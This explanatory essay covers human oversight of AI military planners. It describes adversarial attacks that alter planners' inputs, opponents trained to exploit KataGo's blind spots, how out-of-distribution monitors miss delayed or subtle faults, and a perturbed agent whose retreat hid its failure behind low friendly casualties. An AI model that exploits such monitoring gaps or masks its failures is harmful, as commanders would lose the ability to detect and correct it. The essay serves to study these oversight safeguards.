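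Dabholkar and colleagues trained agents with PPO and A3C for two scenarios. In TigerClaw, the agents attacked across a wadi, and in the other, they defended Fort Irwin against an enemy advancing from the Bicycle Lake area. The researchers ran 100 battles per condition, and in most cases the median reward fell steeply even with very small alterations.

In TigerClaw, the PPO agent's aviation units, which were crucial to winning, finished with 2 percent of their health on average, while the enemy's aviation kept 77 percent. Friendly groups moved back and forth around one spot or headed for areas with no enemy. In the defensive scenario, the agent normally pursued the attackers, but with altered inputs it retreated to the bottom of the map. The enemy force survived largely intact, but the agent's own losses rose only slightly because it avoided the fight, so a commander who judged the planner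 by friendly casualties alone would have noticed little.

These agents carried out their own orders, so the study doesn't show how many of the bad orders a commander would have refused. A commander with an accurate map might well question an order to send the tanks to an empty area. If the attacker has also altered the map's data, the same order can look sensible.

The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the policy network's internals and can change its observations during the battle. An enemy with a stolen copy of the software might manage this, but most enemies would know much less. The results therefore show that the weakness exists, but not how often an enemy could exploit it. Dabholkar and colleagues also chose a quick method over more powerful ones, so the results are not a worst case.

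Partly trained agents were less affected. The A3C agent on TigerClaw, which had learned the task poorly, kept most of its reward even under larger alterations. To test whether the algorithm was responsible, the researchers stopped training a PPO agent after 1 million steps instead of about 40 million. Its reward was then similar to the A3C agent's, and it resisted the attack in much the same way. The outputs of both networks barely changed when the input changed slightly.

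The partly trained agents also fought worse, so this is not a reason to stop training early. A planner that gave the same order in every situation would be immune to false inputs but useless. Dabholkar and colleagues leave the link between training quality and robustness to further research. They also found that small alterations to the map image did most of the damage, while alterations to the list of numbers had only a minor effect. The OpSim agents, which the study did not include, receive no image and so might react differently.

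### Opponents that train against the program

An enemy can also defeat a planner without tampering with its data, by steering the battle into a situation the planner handles badly. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. These opponents lose to human amateurs, but they won more than 97 percent of games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. Training them took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

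Their main method leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. People easily learn to see this danger. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its opponent had the same blind spot and never exploited the mistake.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The table shows the share of games the defended program lost, with the number of positions it examined before each move in brackets. KataGo needs only 64 positions for superhuman play, while the transformer program in the last row needs about 32,768 to match top human players.

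| Defence | Against the earlier attacks | Against newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-made examples of the attack | 0% | 91% (512) and, for a later version, 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained in turn | A few percent | 81% (512) but 4% (4,096) for one opponent; 42% (65,536) for another |
| A transformer, a different type of neural network | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

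Each defence dealt fairly well with existing attacks but failed against a new one, usually another version of the ring. The opponent that won 81 percent of its games needed less than 5 percent of the defender's computing. More search helped against some opponents but not all. Tseng and colleagues kept the same conclusion in the peer-reviewed 2025 version.

A network that combines transformer layers with conventional ones may do better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that this design reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 percent, but they measured this on 24 existing games. The defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against existing attacks, so the mixed network needs a test against an opponent trained to beat it.

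A robust program should be easy to build for Go, since the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board. The TigerClaw agents trained on far less variety, against a scripted enemy, so they are probably no harder to exploit. An enemy would first need a way to practise against them, though, as the Go opponents had when they could query the program's network without limit during training. That is a good reason to guard copies of a planner as closely as war plans.

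The Go results also support keeping a person in charge of the decision. KataGo lost by making moves that a human would not make, so a human partner able to reject them could have prevented many of the defeats. A commander has the same advantage only if officers can recognize the planner's blind spots as easily.

### Training on many versions of the battle

The most direct safeguard is to vary the simulator during training, a method called domain randomisation. The planner then maximises its average return over many versions of the battle:

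maximise E_ξ [ E[ G | π, ξ ] ]

where G is the return and ξ stands for everything that changes between versions, such as ground conditions, enemy plans, weapon ranges and lost reports.

A plan with a high average success rate can still fail often in some conditions. Suppose the river track is dry in 80 percent of training battles and muddy in the rest. The track plan succeeds 95 percent of the time when the track is dry and 30 percent when it is muddy, while a hill road succeeds 75 percent of the time either way. The track averages 82 percent, so a planner that cannot observe the mud always chooses it. A planner that receives a report on the ground can take the track when it is dry and the road when it is muddy, which raises its success rate to 91 percent. Variety in training therefore helps most when the planner also receives information about which conditions it faces.

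Designers can vary training only in ways they think of, so the bridge-laying vehicle would still be missing if nobody had added it. Nine rounds of Go training, an elaborate form of varied training, still left a weakness that a new opponent found. The Fort Irwin scenario can start with random forces, but Dabholkar and colleagues did not test whether varied training makes a command agent more robust.

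### Doubt and unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also train several models on the same battles from different random starting points and measure how far they disagree. For M critics, each with its own value estimate V_m, the variance is

D(s) = (1/M) Σ ( V_m(s) − V̄(s) )²

where V̄ is their average. In a familiar situation, five critics might give values of 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. In a strange one they might give 15, 20, 60, 95 and 110, with a standard deviation of about 38, and the screen could say that the planner has no reliable estimate. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) combines this idea with varied training, so that engineers can judge whether a new environment is familiar to a policy before they let it act there.

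Disagreement among the critics does not reliably reveal simulator errors. If all five trained in a simulator that wrongly lets tanks drive through mud at 20 km/h, they will agree on the wrong value. False reports that describe an ordinary battle will not make them disagree either.

Other detectors compare current data with data from normal operation. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight of them on a learned policy for a lunar-lander game. They introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, delayed observations and a stuck engine control, a third of the way through each run, with 20 runs per fault. Three of the detectors performed as follows, averaged over all the faults:

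| Detector | Chance that a faulty moment scores higher than a normal one | Normal moments flagged if it catches 95% of faulty ones | Average delay before its alarm, out of 334 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a model that predicts the next state | 87% | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics over a moving window | 84% | 38% | 49 |
| Disagreement within a group of models | 72% | 64% | 132 |

A detector guessing at random would score 50 percent in the first column of figures. The delays were measured at each detector's own alarm level, not the level used for the false-alarm figures. The prediction model ranked moments best, but its alarm level was so cautious that it often gave no alarm until the run was nearly over.

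A headquarters could not work with these error rates. A detector that checks once a minute and flags 38 percent of normal moments would raise over 110 false alarms in a five-hour battle. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can teach operators to ignore alerts, while missed detections let dangerous operation continue. It also tested a new signal that compares how likely a change is forwards and backwards in time, and found that the comparison added no benefit.

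Detection scores varied widely around these averages, depending on the fault. The best detectors almost always distinguished noisy or missing sensor data from normal data. For delayed observations, the best score was only 70 percent, because an old observation looks exactly like a normal one. This is a problem for a commander, whose reports are often several minutes old. Small faults were also hard to detect. The prediction model scored 61 percent when a fault made every movement 15 percent larger than normal, and 93 percent when movements were 120 percent larger.

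Mittag and colleagues present these results as a demonstration of their test method, using one policy in one game. None of the faults in their tests came from an opponent trying to avoid detection. A command planner has many more inputs, and no published study seems to have measured how well such detectors work on a command planner.

### Checking the battle picture

Against false information, the headquarters needs a source that the enemy has not also reached. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the report of the enemy reserve is false. A drone with its own sensor and data link would confirm a true report 90 percent of the time and a false one 5 percent of the time. If it confirms the report, the chance that the report is false drops to

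0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.6 percent

If the "second source" is another screen that displays the same report, it will match the report whether or not the report is true, so the chance stays at 10 percent. Staff therefore need to know where each symbol on the map came from. Decoys are harder to deal with because they can look real on two separate cameras at once.

Staff can also move a few uncertain positions slightly in the software and ask for new recommendations. If shifting one enemy company by 100 metres changes the recommendation from attack to retreat, the commander should confirm that company's position before acting. Dabholkar and colleagues call for tools that detect and block altered inputs, but they did not test any.

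### Handing the decision back

A runtime monitor runs such checks while the planner is working. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes one type, a safety wrapper that compares observed behaviour with learned behaviour. When the difference is too large, the system can switch to a simpler method that engineers have verified, or return the decision to a person. Masks and shields only block particular orders while the planner keeps running.

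When a situation differs from training, a machine may fall back on a simpler method such as stopping, but a force that stops in the middle of a battle may put itself in more danger. In a headquarters, the fallback could be a calculator that divides each unit's distance by its measured speed and lists the units that can arrive in time. It would not find clever plans, but staff could check every result by hand.

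The bridge example shows how a handover could work. At 10:00 the scout sees the enemy reserve, which will reach the bridge at 10:30. The order reaches the tank company at 10:14, and the planner predicts that the company will reach the bridge by 10:26.

1. **10:16.** The company should have covered about 670 metres, but its position tracker shows 270. The monitor records the difference and waits for a second check, because one bad position reading could have caused it.
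2. **10:17.** The company has covered 400 metres instead of 1,000, and the monitor raises the alarm. The software stops showing new recommendations from the learned planner and marks the 90 percent forecast as invalid. It leaves existing orders in force, since recalling the company automatically could make matters worse.
3. **10:17.** The calculator takes over. At 8 km/h the company will arrive at 10:44, 14 minutes after the enemy. An artillery battery could cover the bridge by 10:30, but its order takes three minutes to arrive and its crews need five to prepare. The commander therefore has to decide by 10:22.
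4. **10:18.** The commander acknowledges the alarm and takes over. If nobody acknowledges it within a minute, the software alerts the deputy.
5. **10:19.** An officer calls the company by radio and asks where it is. The tracker could be delayed or false, and the calculator uses the same tracker. The company confirms that it is stuck in mud.
6. **10:21.** The commander orders the battery to cover the bridge and sends the company to a position further back.

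For this to work, the alarm has to tell the commander more than "planner unavailable". Its first line should give the decision due and its deadline, for example "Tanks will miss the bridge by 14 minutes. Decide on artillery by 10:22." The lines below should give the reason for the alarm, the time of the last reliable forecast, the data that may be wrong, every order already issued, and what each unit will do if it receives no new order. Without the list of orders, the commander might redirect a unit that another part of the plan depends on.

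The alarm left five minutes for the decision. If the monitor had waited for five more checks to avoid false alarms, it would have gone off at 10:22, too late for the radio call. Whoever sets a monitor therefore has to consider how long a person needs to take over, as well as how many false alarms the staff will tolerate. Mittag and colleagues measured how long detectors took to raise an alarm, but no published experiment appears to have timed a commander taking over from a learned planner.

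The commander can switch the planner off without waiting for an alarm. Switching it back on takes more care, because the forecast errors may stop just because the company has left the mud, even though the planner's model of the track is still wrong. Staff should first correct the speed for every muddy route and rerun the current plan. They can then run the planner in the background and compare its forecasts with events before it recommends anything again.

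## Human oversight arrangements

The handover in the bridge example depended on choices people made before the battle. They decided how far the tank company could fall behind before the alarm sounded, that the software must not recall a company by itself, and that the deputy would get the alarm if the commander did not respond.

Before the operation, the commander sets limits on the planner. These cover which units it may include in its proposals, in what area and until when, how many losses a plan may risk, and who may approve which orders. During the operation, someone approves each proposal or has a short time to veto it, and someone can stop the planner altogether. The software records its proposals and what people did. Afterwards, staff compare the record with what happened and correct the limits, the planner or the training.

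A headquarters needs limits, approval, a way to stop the planner, and later review because each has its own weakness. Limits cover only what someone foresaw. Approval works only if the person has the time and information to refuse, and people can stop the planner only after they notice a fault. Review comes too late to help the operation it examines, but it can uncover faults that nobody could see during the battle, such as a simulation that uses the wrong speed for moving through mud.

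The power to stop a planner should lie with the people who use it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or significantly change an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a headquarters from losing its planner during a battle. But a company that discovers a dangerous fault also cannot switch the planner off on its own, so it needs a fast way to warn every headquarters that uses it.

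### Approval, veto or limits in advance

If the supervisor answers every proposal in time and with equal care, approval and veto lead to the same result, so the choice between them matters only when nobody answers. Suppose that a proposal is right with probability p, that carrying out a right one gains B, and that carrying out a wrong one costs H. Going ahead without an answer is worth

p B − (1 − p) H

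which is positive when p > H / (B + H).

If a wrong camera turn does about as much harm as a right one does good, the planner can act without approval whenever it is right more than half the time. If a wrong troop movement does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90 percent. For a strike in which a mistake does 999 times as much harm as a success does good, it is 99.9 percent. A planner that is right 90 percent of the time could therefore turn the camera unattended, would do as much harm as good on average by moving troops, and should never launch the strike without approval.

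The value of p has to come from current conditions. In the earlier Patriot calculation, only about 70 percent of missile alarms were real, even though the software correctly identified 99.99 percent of friendly flights.

A headquarters could divide its decisions like this:

| Decision | Can people undo it? | Main harm if it is wrong | Time to decide | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a camera or radar to another area | Yes, in seconds | A gap in coverage | Seconds | Limits in advance, such as a flank that must stay under watch |
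| Send an unarmed drone behind enemy lines | Usually | A lost drone and a hint of the plan | Minutes | Veto |
| Move troops behind friendly lines | Yes, but it takes time | Late arrival elsewhere | Minutes to hours | Veto if the radio link is reliable, otherwise approval |
| Move troops into enemy range | Not once fighting starts | Friendly casualties | Minutes to hours | Approval |
| Assign a weapon to a target where people may be present | No | Deaths, including those of civilians | Minutes or longer | Approval of each target, after a check with a separate source |
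| Fire at incoming missiles or unmanned drones | No | A friendly aircraft shot down | Seconds | Limits in advance, and a person who can stop the system |

The last decision is as irreversible as a strike on the ground, and it has a looser arrangement in the table only because nobody could approve each shot in time. The limits have to make up for the looser oversight, for example by blocking fire into the corridors that friendly aircraft use and by expiring when the threat of attack has passed.

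Cyber operations would need separate rows. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* (2026), an opinion article, accepts faster decision cycles more readily in cyber operations because they don't put lives directly at stake on the same scale as physical strikes.

A plan that combines several kinds of decision needs the strictest oversight arrangement that any of them requires. A series of small moves can also restrict the commander's options. If the planner moves three companies behind friendly lines, one at a time and without a veto, it may leave the commander with only one feasible attack. A limit on how much of the force can move without approval would prevent that.

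### Whether an approval is real

In the Air Force's DASH 2 trial, a single program could produce about 300 options per problem and 6,000 in an hour. At ten seconds an option, one person would need almost 17 hours to review an hour's output, so the headquarters would need 17 people doing nothing else to keep up with one program. Even then, each reviewer would have time to look at a route on a map but probably not to notice that the plan ignores the weather.

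The commander in the bridge example has five minutes, enough to study five options for a minute each. If the software started with 300, it has discarded 295 of them. This filtering is a large part of the decision, and the commander does not check it by approving the final choice. The options that remain can also settle the outcome. If the screen shows one sound plan and four with obvious faults, the commander will pick the sound one, and the record will look like a free choice among five.

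Commanders can oversee the filter by approving its ranking rule before the operation and by having staff audit what it discards. Suppose the filter drops a plan the commander would have preferred to every plan shown on the screen in 5 percent of problems. Staff who check all the options for 59 randomly chosen problems have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such case, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. At ten seconds an option, the audit takes about 49 hours of work, so it belongs in exercises and in the review after an operation.

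Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian news report that cites The Washington Post, states that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds on average. A team that spent ten minutes on each target could check 144 a day, so checking them all would take seven teams working around the clock. Outsiders cannot judge from the total alone whether the approvals were real, because they would also need to know how many people checked the targets and how long they took.

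A minimum review time could help, but its length should depend on the kind of decision. ARI's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* explains that an operator needs time to perceive what is there, then understand what it means, and only then project what will happen next. It also gives the main objection, that even a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage against an enemy whose systems fire at machine speed. This objection is good in missile defence but weak in the bridge example, where reports and orders take six of the 14 minutes and five seconds would be far too short for a useful review anyway.

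During exercises, instructors could test the commander's approvals directly by mixing 20 unworkable plans in with the planner's real proposals. If the commander approves ten of them, the chance of accepting wrong advice is about 50 percent, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way.

### Judgement beforehand or in each case

Sam White (2026), deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, believes that events are moving faster than people can approve actions. US officers have long described decisions as a loop in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts. White sees this loop turning into "predict-act", in which software acts as soon as its confidence in a prediction passes a preset level. The commander's main task would then be to set the conditions before the fight.

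White also warns that an enemy could feed the software false signals, and that two automated forces could react to each other's mistakes. He compares this with the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs erased roughly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. He wants commanders to demand near-certainty in a tense crisis and to accept less certainty in fast defensive action. The software should default to a defensive or standby posture when it is uncertain. Special teams should try to fool their own side's software, and staff should face random audits in which they reconstruct the reasoning behind a machine's plan by hand.

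White's argument is convincing for the weapons he cites, such as the Phalanx gun that protects ships and the Iron Dome missile defence system, because they have only seconds to respond. It is weaker for courses of action, which he also expects commanders to authorise in advance, because he gives no evidence that approving them takes too long. In the bridge example, the commander's review fitted within the available time.

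The formula above gives the right preset confidence level if p is the true chance of success, but the software has only its own estimate, which stayed at 90 percent while the company was stuck in mud. One reader replied to White that a confidence score used in battle depends on earlier choices, including the training data, the reward function and the assumptions about the enemy. The reader recommends pauses for human judgement that vary with the level of command and the consequences, which would restore human approval for the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

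The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and works to develop the law of armed conflict, holds that the rules on attacks are addressed to people, who must make the legal judgements for a specific attack in the circumstances of the time. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. It also requires them to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has not joined this treaty, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Some legal scholars apply the same reasoning to decision-support software, arguing that a commander who approves targets too quickly to question them has not really made the judgement the law requires.

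The two positions partly overlap. The ICRC's 2021 recommendations would permit some autonomous weapons, within limits on the type of target and the duration, area and scale of use. An attack in the legal sense can include many shots. The positions differ mostly on how much may change between the commander's judgement and the strike.

Suppose a commander authorises attacks on vehicles in an area that civilians enter at random, twice an hour on average. If the authorisation lasts an hour, the chance that civilians enter during that time is 1 − e⁻², or 86 percent. If it lasts five minutes, the chance is about 15 percent. Unlike a day-long authorisation for a whole front, a five-minute authorisation for a small area comes close to a judgement about one attack.

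Military proponents add that machines may reduce errors and harm. NSPM-11 makes this claim about AI in general, predicting that it will enable precise operations "that minimize harm to civilians". The claim is plausible, since software doesn't get tired and can check every plan against a full list of protected sites. But the DASH trials measured whether plans were workable, and their published results don't cover civilian harm.

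A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee less harm if the software makes more strikes possible. Suppose a staff plans 100 strikes and 4 percent hit the wrong target. If software halves the error rate but the staff plans 300 strikes, the number of strikes on the wrong target rises from four to six. Proponents could reply that the additional strikes might end the war sooner, but they would need evidence for that too.

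Commanders should set limits for every operation, since limits take little time during the fight. Relying on limits alone is justified only where nobody could respond in time. When a planner works over minutes, a person has time to judge each attack, as long as the headquarters keeps the number of proposals low enough.

### Does the US directive cover advice?

The main US policy on autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each engagement. It expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

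Whether it covers a planner therefore depends on how closely the planner's output connects to a weapon. On a plain reading of the definitions:

| What the planner does | Likely status | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes routes and positions for troops | Not a weapon system | The directive does not apply |
| Ranks targets within a weapon system, and an operator selects one | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon system | Rules on design, testing and training apply, but no special senior review |
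| Selects targets and engages them without an operator's choice | Part of an autonomous weapon system | Senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before use, with some exceptions |

It is less clear which rules apply when staff choose from a ranked target list on a headquarters screen and copy their choice into a separate weapon system. The directive also specifies what an operator has to select. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but "enemy tanks" in general does not. A commander who authorises a planner to attack any tank it finds has therefore not selected the targets in the directive's sense.

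The exceptions to the senior review could cover a system like the drone defence that Palmas simulated. One exempts supervised weapons that defend a manned installation against a mass attack, if they target objects rather than people and an operator can intervene. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still read the directive as being about drones and munitions, even though the decision to strike is increasingly made in the software that directs them. They would widen the directive's scope by counting any software as an autonomous weapon system if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't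 Need an Overhaul* argues that people already confuse the directive's categories, and that officials should make the smaller change of tightening the existing definitions.

Neither proposal clearly solves the problem of rushed approval. An operator who approves every target has provided further human intervention, so a planner that only advises would also fall outside the new definition. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should apply to any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would come closer to covering advice, but their definition is narrower. A rule for advisory planners would have to set standards for the review, such as the time and information the operator needs.

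NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and annual reviews after that. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 revision as the most recent, and it still appears to be the latest public version. Until an update takes effect, the directive continues to exclude systems that are not weapons.

The memorandum itself applies more widely, requiring every AI technology that national security agencies adopt, including an advisory planner, to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, where the planners studied so far are weakest. The memorandum also holds commanders responsible and accountable, but it does so in a paragraph about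 free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, and it does not settle who is accountable for a bad battle plan.

### US strategy and practice

US strategy is moving towards faster adoption of AI. A Pentagon memo of January 2026 set the goal of an "AI-first" force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo gives deadlines for setting it up, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Congress may add its own rules, since a Senate panel has approved some on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

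The Pentagon has also revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on the new text, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine states that in current practice, a human in the loop initiates actions. It envisions future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and states that the speed of warfare may require fully autonomous systems. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

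A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". This is consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes the future. The word "critical" also leaves open the possibility that humans oversee other decisions through a veto or limits set in advance. A public list of which decisions count as critical, like the table above, would allow people to check the official's assurance.

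The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how teams apply the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, which come from a non-binding 2021 memo. KJZZ reports that the auditors surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300 under way. The projects included tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions.

Most of the teams had at least started to follow the guidelines. But four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps to teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. Ten projects are too few to estimate shares for all 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but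 the answers show that a written principle doesn't ensure that anyone will keep monitoring the system.

### Rules in Britain, NATO and the wider world

British policy covers decision support more directly. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, applies to defence AI in general, so it covers an advisory planner even if the planner isn't connected to a weapon. The directive requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI.

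NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, cover AI in general. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments, and they leave each ally to decide how much review a planner's recommendation needs.

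The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not binding, but it is one of the most relevant texts for an advisory planner because it calls for training people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and avoid automation bias. It also calls for testing throughout a system's life and for senior oversight of high-consequence uses.

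International agreement has since weakened. At the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final principles, and the United States and China were not among them.

In September 2026, diplomats in Geneva worked on a United Nations text about lethal autonomous weapons. According to Glavcom and UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which both relay The Washington Post, the US and Russian delegations got several provisions removed on the last day. One would have required a person to verify targets identified by AI before a strike, and others would have required such systems to operate predictably and reliably. The delegations left it to a November meeting to decide whether the advisory talks should lead to a formal mandate or a treaty.

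The deleted verification rule would have mattered for advisory planners because it concerned the human check on a machine's choice of target. It would have helped only if verifying a target required more than clicking to approve it. A state can still impose the requirement on its own forces.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does apply to civilian emergency services, and it classes software as high-risk if it dispatches fire, police or medical services or sets priorities among them. The same planner could therefore be exempt when sold to an army and high-risk when sold to a fire service. For high-risk systems, the Act requires human oversight by people with the necessary competence, training and authority, a way to stop the system, and automatic logs. The design should also help supervisors stay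 aware of automation bias. Armies can adopt the same standards voluntarily.

### Who is responsible for a bad plan

A software planner cannot bear legal responsibility, so it cannot share the blame as a human adviser can. The commander who gives an order remains responsible for it, and the state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces. Under the law, a commander's decision is generally judged by the information reasonably available at the time.

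Blame for a bad result depends heavily on what the commander could have known. Suppose it has rained all night and the planner's documents state that the planner does not model mud. A commander who sends tanks down the river track without asking about the ground has ignored an available warning. If the developers knew about the gap but left it out of the documents, much of the fault lies with them and with the officials who approved the planner for use. If nobody could reasonably have discovered the gap, a bad result may not make anyone guilty of a crime, but the armed forces still have to correct the planner.

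It is also unfair to hold commanders responsible for choices they had no real chance to refuse. If a headquarters gives an officer 300 options and five minutes, the officer becomes a convenient person to blame for choices made by the people who built the filter and set the pace. Those people should answer for their part, which is another reason to record who set the limits, the ranking rule and the time for review.

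AI may also change which commander makes the decision. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command* says that senior commanders have to reconsider how they distribute authority when AI gives them far more data. A general who can see every company's position may be tempted to approve every company's move. This gives each decision more senior approval, but it delays orders while they queue for that approval, and the general may know less about the ground than the captain there. The table of decisions should therefore name the lowest level of command that can approve each kind of order.

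### What an oversight file should contain

A single file for each planner would let a commander, an inspector or a court see how the arrangements work. It should begin with test results, including the number of trials, the simulator, the enemy plans and the failures. Running 59 trials without a failure supports the claim that the failure rate is below 5 percent, but it takes about 300 to support a claim of below 1 percent. Either claim holds only for conditions like those in the trials. For weapon systems, Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, which would be a good standard for planners too.

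The file also has to match the version in use. Under the directive, a previously approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms or intended environment change substantially. Retraining also changes a planner's behaviour, so each retrained version needs its own test results. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires records of the models, versions and significant datasets that teams use to generate or test software. The instruction covers code written with AI, not planners as such, but the same records kept for a planner would show which simulator and battles produced a given policy.

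The list of known limits should be short enough to read before an operation and specific enough to act on. Staff know what to check when they read "Assumes 20 km/h on all tracks; not tested in mud; has no bridge-laying vehicles", but "Performance may vary in adverse conditions" does not help a commander. After each operation, staff can add any faults they found.

The training record should show what each commander has practised, because attendance at a lecture is weak evidence of how an officer handles a bad recommendation. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) recommends planning exercises supported by simulation, with mandatory periods of reflection to counter automation bias. These exercises could include faulty recommendations, a sudden loss of the planner and a plan that the staff must produce by hand. The record would then show how many of the faults each commander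 caught and how long they needed to take over. The reflection periods still need to be tested to see whether they reduce the number of bad plans that officers accept.

During operations, the software should log its advice along with people's responses. For the bridge example, part of the log might look like this:

| Time | What the software showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:06 | Three of ten plans, with the river track first at 90 percent | The commander began the review |
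| 10:11 | No change | The commander approved the river track as the fastest route |
| 10:17 | An alarm, with the company at 400 metres instead of 1,000 | The commander took over at 10:18 |
| 10:21 | Artillery could still cover the bridge by 10:30 | The commander ordered this after the company confirmed by radio that it was stuck |

The full log also needs to include the seven plans not shown on the screen, the data behind the forecast, and the versions of the planner and the simulator. Nobody could audit the filter without the hidden plans. A short reason for each refusal would also help, because the planner should not learn to avoid a road permanently when the commander refused a plan because allied troops were on that road.

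Staff can use the planner's accuracy and the number of refusals to estimate how many wrong recommendations the commander accepted. If a planner is right 90 percent of the time and the commander refused four of 200 logged recommendations, about 20 were probably wrong, and the commander accepted at least 16 or so of those. A low number of overrides can therefore mean that the commander is missing errors. To judge the refusals, staff can simulate what would have happened if the commander had accepted, though a flaw in the simulator would distort the result.

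The file should name the people responsible. One officer approves the planner for the operation after reading the test results and its known limits. The commander who sets the operational limits signs them, and the log records who accepts or refuses each recommendation. When the headquarters changes shift, the incoming officer should sign for the limits in force and every order still on its way to a unit.
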